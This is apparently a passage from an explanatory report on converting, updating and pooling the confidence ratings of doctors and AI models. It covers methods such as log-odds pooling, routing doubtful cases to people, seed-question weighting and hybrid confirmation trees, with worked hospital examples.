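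### Updating the conversion during use

Instead of fitting a conversion once, a system can keep adjusting it as results come in. Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, describes such a method for choosing among the answers of several models. It divides the confidence scale into three equal bands and keeps two running averages for each model in each band, one of its accuracy and one of its stated confidence. After each answer, the accuracy average becomes

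new average = 0.96 × old average + 0.04 × result

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The confidence average changes in the same way. The system then multiplies the model's next rating in that band by accuracy ÷ confidence. If a model has recently been right 60% of the time at an average confidence of 90%, the factor is 0.67 and a stated 90% becomes 60%. When a band has few answers, the system relies more on the model's overall factor.

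Wide bands make the conversion crude. A band that included both 90 and 95 would give the model in the worked example the same factor for both. Its average accuracy in that band would be 81% and its average confidence 93%, so its 90 would become about 79% and its 95 about 83%, instead of 75% and 85%.

The running averages discount old answers quickly. After 50 new answers in a band, the older ones have only 13% of the weight. This helps when the questions change, but it leaves the accuracy figure about as uncertain as one based on 49 answers, with a margin of error of 11 points at a hit rate of 80%. Discounting old answers more slowly would make the figure more precise, but outdated answers would affect it for longer.

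Armstrong tested MARGIN on nine models that moved from easier programming tasks to much harder ones. Without correction, their calibration error on the harder tasks was 67 points. MARGIN reduced it to 13, while a version of Platt scaling that also updated itself reduced it to 15. With a slower setting that had a memory of about 200 answers, MARGIN's error was 47 points. But when 18 models started on the hard tasks with no history, four of the five competing methods did better than MARGIN, by 4 to 9 points.

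On those hard tasks, the models with higher average confidence tended to be less accurate. When exactly one of two models was right, it was the more confident one 42% of the time. After MARGIN's corrections, that rose to 63%.

These results depend on finding out whether every model was right. When the system received the result only for the model it currently trusted most, the calibration error rose by 30 to 34 points, because it rarely got new evidence about the others. A hospital has an advantage because one confirmed diagnosis shows whether the doctor and every model were right. But if every answer is "no pneumonia" and the patient goes home, the hospital may never learn whether that was correct.

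### When the model changes

Updating a model can make its old conversion wrong. Suppose the hospital has learned to read the model's 90 as 75%, and the new version is right 88% of the time when it states 90. The old conversion now understates the model's reliability by 13 points. A real example is Claude Opus, whose calibration error halved from one version to the next in *ConfidenceBench*.

MARGIN would eventually adapt to a new model version, but Armstrong changed only the tasks and kept the models the same, so the experiments don't show how long this would take. Instead of waiting, the hospital can keep several hundred recent cases with confirmed diagnoses, run the new version on all of them before using it, and fit a new conversion. The cases have to stay private, because a model that has seen them in training would look more reliable than it is. Doctors change too, for example after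 a training course, but asking a doctor to repeat 500 diagnoses each time would be impractical.

### Giving everyone the same table of words

Another approach is to standardize what the words mean before anyone answers, as Kent tried to do at the CIA. The hospital could give the doctor and the model the same table, in which "likely" means 70% and "very likely" means 90%. This requires no record of past answers.

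A shared table of phrases and probabilities fixes which phrase goes with a belief of 70%, but it doesn't make the belief accurate. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini the same 12 phrases with the same fixed meanings, and GPT-4o was still better calibrated.

Assigning numbers to the words afterwards has the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues had a small GPT model label its answers "very confident", "moderately confident" or "uncertain", then counted those answers as three votes, two votes or one vote. They chose the weights without measuring how often answers with each label were correct, and they warn against treating the result as evidence of calibration.

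The hospital can use the table and the conversion together. When agents choose from five phrases instead of 101 numbers, answers accumulate much faster for each option, so the hospital learns each agent's hit rates sooner.

### Borrowing tests from survey research

Survey researchers have long had to compare groups that may use a questionnaire differently. They test for measurement invariance, which means that the same underlying level of a trait leads to the same answers in every group. A simple version describes each answer as

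answer = starting point + slope × trait + error

and checks whether the starting point and slope are the same across groups. If one group has a higher starting point, its members choose higher numbers even when they have no more of the trait. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers need to pass this test before they compare people's scores with language models' scores.

Personality questionnaires have mostly failed to put different agents on one scale. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers didn't form the groups of related traits found in people. Models also differ from one another. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), four models answered a 44-item questionnaire on behalf of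 simulated people. For every pair of models, between 16 and 22 items had different relationships to the underlying traits.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind for the confidence that people and models state. Such a test would provide evidence about whether their ratings reflect the same kind of inner quantity, which hit rates can't show. But confidence is easier to check than personality, because researchers can compare an answer with the truth, while no answer key exists for how conscientious someone is.

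Anchoring vignettes, another survey technique, could also help. Everyone rates the same short description of an imaginary person, so differences in the ratings show how people use the scale. *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* used vignettes to show that people in different countries used the ends and middle of the scale differently, and correcting for this changed the countries' rankings. But when He, Chung and Van De Vijver applied vignettes and other correction methods to a 2012 school survey in 64 countries, in *An Examination of Different Scale Usage Correction Procedures*, both the averages and the relationships between answers depended on the method.

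A vignette about confidence might describe Maria, who has ruled out two of four possible answers and is guessing between the other two. The right rating for her answer is 50%. Someone who rates it 65% may be using the scale too generously, and the hospital could learn this without any confirmed diagnoses.

This works only if agents rate Maria the way they rate themselves, which is doubtful for language models. They can be more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the same answer comes from a user. A model could easily calculate that Maria has a 50% chance and still state 95% confidence in its own guess about an X-ray.

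## What happens when human and AI confidence are pooled?

Pooling combines several judgments, each with a stated confidence, into one decision or probability. Suppose the hospital has converted everyone's confidence to a common scale. For one patient, the doctor says "pneumonia" with 90% confidence, while models X and Y each output "no pneumonia" with 70% confidence. Even if the conversion is perfect, the result depends on the rule used to combine these judgments.

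### Six ways to combine three opinions

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 vote against 2 | No pneumonia |
| Weight each vote by its confidence | 0.9 against 0.7 + 0.7 | No pneumonia |
| Average the probabilities of pneumonia | (90% + 30% + 30%) ÷ 3 = 50% | Undecided |
| Follow the most confident agent | 90% against 70% | Pneumonia |
| Add the log-odds | 2.20 − 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.50 | Pneumonia, 62% |
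| Accept X's answer if X is at least 80% sure, otherwise ask the doctor | 70% is below 80% | Pneumonia |

Weighting votes by confidence gives half a vote to an agent who is 50% sure, but on a yes-or-no question that agent is guessing and should have no influence. Weighting by log-odds avoids this problem. Log-odds, which are also used in Platt scaling, equal ln(c ÷ (1 − c)), where c is the agent's confidence. They are zero at 50% and rise increasingly steeply above it, to 0.85 at 70% and 2.20 at 90%.

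Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. The doctor's 90% is odds of 9 to 1 for pneumonia, and each model's 70% is odds of 7 to 3 against it. Dividing 9 by 7/3 once for each of the two models gives odds of 1.65 to 1 for pneumonia, or 62%. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021) explain in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* that no other rule can do better if everyone's confidence is accurate and their errors are independent. With only two agents, the rule picks the more confident one's answer.

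Independence is hard to achieve in a hospital. Meyen and colleagues themselves give the example of radiologists who look at the same X-ray, where a poor image makes all their opinions less reliable. If models X and Y always give the same answer, Y's opinion adds nothing to X's. Counting the two models as one opinion raises the probability of pneumonia from 62% to 79%.

The simple sum also assumes that half of such patients have pneumonia. If only 20% do, a model's estimate of 30% is some evidence for pneumonia, even though its answer is still "no pneumonia". To avoid counting the base rate three times, the hospital has to subtract the base rate's log-odds (−1.39) twice from the sum, which raises the total to 3.28 and the probability of pneumonia to 96%.

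Meyen and colleagues designed their experiment so that both conditions held. Seven groups of three students watched different sequences of red and blue discs and judged whether a fair or a biased coin had produced them. After discussion, the groups were about as accurate as the log-odds rule and more accurate than a majority vote. But they weighted members' votes more equally than the rule does and were less confident in the result.

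### When the surer partner is wrong

Psychologists have studied the rule "follow the most confident" mainly in pairs of people. *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015) describes how Koriat first tested it on pairs who never met. He matched people with similar scores and standardised their confidence, so that someone who always gives high numbers wouldn't win every disagreement. For each question, he took the more confident partner's answer. On a visual task and a general-knowledge quiz, this rule was more accurate than the better member of the pair.

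Choosing the more confident partner's answer failed when Koriat added questions that most people get wrong. On those questions, this rule did worse than the worse member of the pair, and the best policy was to take the less confident partner's answer. Koriat's explanation is that people with similar experience draw on similar clues and feel sure when the clues agree. Confidence therefore indicates how popular an answer is, so it is a good sign of accuracy only when the majority is right.

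Real conversation doesn't solve the problem. In a later experiment, 40 pairs of students judged which of two irregular lines was longer, first alone and then together. Koriat chose eight straightforward items, which most people get right, and eight misleading ones, which most get wrong. Alone, the students got 82% of the straightforward items right and 33% of the misleading ones, though their confidence on the misleading ones averaged 72%. Discussion improved their answers to the straightforward items and worsened their answers to the misleading ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed (57.7% alone, 57.2% together). When a pair agreed on a wrong answer to a misleading item, average confidence rose from 72% to 80%.

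A second experiment gave the same pattern with statements such as "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida" (Lima is slightly further east). These results are weak evidence of how often pairs do harm in practice, because Koriat deliberately included far more misleading items than people would normally meet. But the hospital can't tell in advance which of its X-rays are misleading. A panel of chatbots could also amplify shared mistakes, since most of the chatbots Cash and colleagues compared on trivia were overconfident on the same questions.

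### Partners who match each other's confidence

People who work together also adjust how they express confidence. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Bang and colleagues (2017). Partners saw each other's answers and confidence ratings, and a computer took the answer given with more confidence as the joint decision. The partners' average ratings became more alike than those of people working alone, which Bang and colleagues called confidence matching. It worked best when the partners were equally skilled, because each partner's answer was then chosen in about the right share of disagreements.

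Matching each other's confidence makes a pair less accurate when one partner is much better. Suppose an expert is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and a novice on 60%, and their errors are independent. If the expert always states 80% confidence and the novice 60%, following the more confident partner means following the expert, and the pair is right 80% of the time. If both state 70% instead, they have to settle disagreements at random. They disagree on 44% of the questions, so the pair's accuracy falls to 70%, worse than the expert alone.

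Blanchard and colleagues had 105 pairs answer general-knowledge questions and measured how much the partners' confidence ratings converged on each question. Convergence was associated with gains in accuracy when partners saw only each other's answers and ratings, but not when they talked. Talking improved accuracy the most overall, probably because people could ask for reasons instead of relying on a rating.

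When people's confidence ratings move towards a partner's, the ratings may not reflect what they privately think. *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching* used people's search for further information as a sign of their private confidence. Without feedback, both their ratings and their searching shifted to fit their partner's confidence. When they received feedback and had to follow a rule for joint decisions, only their ratings shifted. If a hospital always follows whichever is more confident, the doctor or the model, the doctor may likewise learn to raise her ratings so that her judgement is followed. This would add to the drift towards an AI's confidence that Li and colleagues found.

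### Sending doubtful cases to people

Confidence can instead be used for routing, where the AI decides the cases in which its confidence is above a threshold and people decide the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged whether each sentence was accurate, and so did several people recruited online.

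| Who judged | Share right, all 1,918 sentences | Share right, 280 sentences with AI confidence of 0.62 or less |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority vote of the people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI above 0.62, people otherwise | 89.3% | 71.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low. Replacing the AI's answers with theirs on those sentences corrected about 30 more errors than it introduced, a net gain equal to 1.6% of all the sentences. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.012). This is an example of complementarity, in which a human and an AI together are more accurate than either alone.

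Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold because it did well on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which inflates the result slightly. A range of other thresholds also beat the AI, so the choice probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The AI's confidence was the share of up to 50 repeated attempts that gave the same verdict, not a level the AI stated, so stated confidence might not work as well.

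The information people see before they answer also matters. When the fact-checker showed them its search results and quotations but not its verdict, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. Showing its reasoning, verdict and confidence made people rely on it too much. Once people had improved at the task with practice, the evidence no longer helped, and the more leading kinds of help did harm.

### The same idea on a wider range of questions

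Xu and colleagues tested routing with recalibrated confidence on 1,586 questions from eight sources, including graduate-level science, long reading passages and the detection of deceptive behavior. They used 40% of the questions to recalibrate stated confidence and choose thresholds, then tested the routing rules on the other 952. The AI, GPT-5-mini, got 68.9% of these right, a majority of people got 49.9%, and the best routing rules got 69.3%.

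That is a gain of about four questions. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, barely above the 5% false-positive rate that such tests usually allow. If a routing rule changed an answer from wrong to right, or the reverse, in 3% of cases, researchers would need nearly 15,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a net gain of 0.4 percentage points. The result is compatible with a small benefit, no benefit or slight harm.

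Even perfect routing between people and the AI would have reached only about 78% accuracy, because people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions. Based on the overall figures, only the AI was right on about 28%. When exactly one side was right, it was therefore the AI about three times in four, and a rule has to pick the right side more often than that to beat the AI alone.

GPT-5-mini's confidence was similar whether its answers were right or wrong. On the three sets about deception, every measure of its confidence that Xu and colleagues tried had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Those sets offered some of the best opportunities for people to help. On one of them, people were slightly more accurate than the AI (83% against 82%), and they noticed attempts at manipulation, while the AI was better at noticing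 technical threats.

Xu's results differ most clearly from those of Jain and colleagues on the questions where the AI was least sure. Jain's participants beat the AI on these questions by 11 points. In Xu's study, people got 28.4% of the low-confidence test questions right and the AI got 37.7%, so the questions sent to people were even harder for them than for the AI. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers before answering, they got 38.3% right. About two-thirds of the improvement came on questions the AI had answered correctly, and the improvement on those it had got wrong was not statistically significant. Experts might have done better than Xu's participants, who were members of the public, especially on graduate-level science.

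### How much can pooling gain?

The hospital can work out the most it could gain before choosing a rule. Suppose it has 1,000 old cases with confirmed diagnoses:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 700 | 150 |
| Model wrong | 60 | 90 |

The model alone is right in 85% of cases. A rule that chooses between the human's answer and the model's can be right in at most 91%, because both are wrong in 90 cases. If the questions are yes-or-no, the two disagree in 210 cases, and always choosing the model's answer is right in 150 of those, or 71%. Using confidence to choose therefore improves on the model alone only if it picks the right answer in more than 71% of the disagreements.

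When two agents are equally accurate, choosing the more confident agent's answer improves accuracy if that agent is right in more than half of their disagreements. But correlated errors make disagreements less frequent, which limits the gain. If both agents are right 80% of the time, they disagree in 32% of cases when their errors are independent and in 8% when the error correlation is 0.75. If the more confident agent is right in 60% of disagreements, accuracy rises by 3.2 percentage points with independent errors and 0.8 with correlated ones.

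Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that once the correlation between human and AI errors passes a threshold, no rule that uses only the two answers and their confidence can beat the better agent, because both agents are mostly guessing when they disagree. Below the threshold, gains are possible, and they are larger when the agents differ more in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

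The exact correlation threshold is hard to trust. For two equally accurate agents, the published formula reduces to a² ÷ (1 − a), where a is their accuracy. This gives a threshold of 0.5 for agents who are right half the time but 3.2 for agents who are right 80% of the time, which is impossible because no correlation can exceed 1. Guo and colleagues describe the formula as an approximation for agents close to chance, yet they illustrate it with agents who are right 80% of the time and give them a threshold of 0.8. They then write that more accurate agents need a lower correlation, although both the formula and their example imply the opposite. They only sketch the proofs.

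The impossibility result also depends on the assumed model of how confidence arises. Two equally accurate agents with highly correlated errors still disagree occasionally. If the more confident agent is right in even 51% of those disagreements, pooling improves accuracy.

Data from Guo and colleagues support the general point. In 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-recognition program, combining the two gained 4.2 points on average when the error correlation was below the threshold. When it was above, the average gain was 0.3 points, which was not significantly different from zero. They also cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-AI combinations did worse on average than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The hospital shouldn't assume that adding a second opinion helps.

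### A less accurate AI can be the better partner

Since confidence has to show whose answer to take, an AI that knows when it is wrong may help more than one that is right more often. Imagine a person who gets 55% of questions right and can choose between two assistants. The first is right 66% of the time and always equally confident, so the person can do no better than to follow it every time and get 66%. The second is right only 55% of the time but is confident exactly when it is right. The person can follow it on those questions and answer the other 45% alone, for a total of

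0.55 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 80%

provided the remaining questions are no harder for the person than the rest.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) tested this with 110 people, who watched colored dots move for three seconds and said which of four colors was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence and could change their own. Each person worked with one of five simulated assistants.

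| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People with the less accurate AI in the last row did significantly better than those with any of the AIs in the first three. A hospital choosing between two models therefore needs the more accurate one if the model will decide alone. If doctors can overrule the model, the hospital may do better with the one whose confidence is reliably higher when it is right than when it is wrong.

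The experiment shows what is possible when an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly. Its AUROC of 0.99 is far above what researchers usually find for language models' stated confidence, and raising AUROC from 0.50 to 0.76 added only about 2 points. Participants also saw the right answer after each of the 100 questions, which gave them ample opportunity to learn what the AI's confidence numbers meant. A person who is only guessing should always follow the AI, so they do best with the more accurate AI, however well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

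### Testing a panel before listening to it

When a panel has many members, the hospital needs to decide how much weight to give each one. In 1991, Roger Cooke published a method he had developed for weighting human experts. Before the experts answer the questions of interest, they give probabilities for test questions, called seed questions, whose answers the organizers already know. Experts who do well on these get more weight.

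Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted this to language models. Each model states a probability for every option of a multiple-choice question. On the seed questions for one subject, the researchers take the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each right answer, and average these to get a score s. The model's weight in that subject is

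weight = e^s ÷ (sum of e^s over all the models)

Suppose that on two seed questions, model A assigns probabilities of 80% and 50% to the right answers, and model B assigns 99% and 1%. For two questions, e^s is the square root of the product of the two probabilities, which is 0.63 for A and 0.10 for B. A gets 86% of the weight and B gets 14%, mostly because B assigned only 1% to the right answer on the second question. The pooled forecast is the weighted average of the models' probabilities.

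Zheng and Zhang tried this on a panel of seven models, including strong ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and weaker ones such as GPT-OSS-20B. The table shows results on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. A confident error is a wrong answer given a probability above 70%.

| Method | Share right | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Equal averaging | 83.8% | 1.8% |
| Majority vote | 84.2% | 5.0% |
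| Weights from the share of seed questions right, by subject | 85.3% | 1.8% |
| One log-score weight per model | 87.0% | 1.8% |
| Log-score weights by subject | 87.8% | 1.8% |
| Best single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 88.0% | 3.3% |

Weighting made up for nearly all of the loss from averaging strong and weak models equally, but the weighted panel didn't beat the best model. A hospital that has seed questions can use them to find the best model and then ask only that one, which also costs less. On the easier MMLU test, the weighted panel did slightly better than the best model (94.3% against 93.5%).

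The panel's lower rate of confident errors is a weaker advantage than it looks. Whenever models disagree, averaging lowers the highest probability, so fewer answers, right or wrong, exceed 70%. Averaging the models equally produced as few confident errors as the weighted panel, even though it got more questions wrong.

The number of seed questions matters because the method estimates a separate weight for each model in each subject. With five seed questions per subject, the panel got 85.9% right using these separate weights, less than the 86.5% it got with one weight per model. With 50 per subject, it did better with separate weights (87.4%) than with one weight per model (86.8%).

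Giving each model a separate weight for each subject helps most when a model is good at one subject and bad at another. To test this, Zheng and Zhang combined three real models with five artificial experts, some of which were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. On economics questions, equal weights got 67% right, one weight per model got 85%, and separate weights by subject got 89%. Real models seldom have such clear-cut weaknesses, but a hospital might well have a model that works well for adults and poorly for children.

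These weights reduce the influence of a model that is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 99%, but they don't recalibrate it, so its 99% still enters the average as 99%. The hospital could recalibrate each model's probabilities before weighting them, using separate cases for each step.

### Using no stated confidence at all

All these rules need informative confidence, and most also need a record of past answers. The hybrid confirmation tree needs neither. A person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without knowing either answer.

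If each person is right with probability h, the AI with probability m, and their errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. With doctors who are right 80% of the time and a model that is right 90% of the time, the tree is right 92.8% of the time and needs a second doctor for 26% of patients. If the model is right 95% of the time, the tree is right 94.4% of the time, which is slightly worse than the model alone.

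In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated the tree using existing answers from six datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and criminal rearrest. The tree beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human answers. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets, because the AI was more accurate than the people and their errors overlapped.

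Hospitals often can't let an AI decide alone, for legal or ethical reasons, so they usually show a doctor the AI's answer and let her decide. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with the tree on ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 4.5 points on average.

The difference came from how each method settles disagreements. The table shows how often the final answer was right when the first person and the AI disagreed.

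| | Person sees the AI's advice | Second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 80% | 47% |

People who had already formed an opinion mostly kept it, whether or not the AI was right, while a second person had no opinion to defend. This made the tree worse at catching the AI's mistakes, but the AI was right in 77% of all cases, so the tree gained more than it lost. A hospital that worries mainly about rare, serious AI errors might reasonably prefer the adviser.

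The comparison isn't quite fair, because the tree used a second person in roughly a fifth to a half of the cases, depending on the data, while the adviser method used only one. Some of the 4.5 points may come from the extra human judgment rather than from keeping the answers independent. In three of 16 comparisons, the tree also did worse than an AI adviser that explained its answers. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so the second person's decision was little better than chance.

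### When each rule is defensible

| Rule | Reasonable when |
|---|---|
| Use the best single agent | It is clearly more accurate than the others, and confidence doesn't reveal its mistakes |
| Follow the most confident agent | Everyone's confidence is on a common scale, and questions that mislead most agents are rare |
| Weight votes by raw confidence | Rarely, since even a pure guess gets half a vote |
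| Add log-odds | Each agent's confidence is accurate, and their errors are close to independent |
| Route doubtful cases to people | People are more accurate than the AI on the cases below the threshold |
| Weight a panel by seed questions | Members differ in quality, and the seed questions resemble the real ones |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | No good record of confidence exists, a person must approve each decision, and a capable second person is available |

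In the example with the hospital's 1,000 old cases, the model alone is right in 85%, so a combined rule has to do better than that. The hospital should choose its rule and any threshold on one batch of cases and test them on another. It should also look separately at the 60 cases where only the doctor was right. If her confidence was high and the model's was low in most of them, routing or following the surer agent may work. If the model was as confident in those cases as in the rest, no rule based on its confidence will identify them, and the hospital would do better to look for other signs that it should ask the doctor, such as a blurred image or a rare disease.
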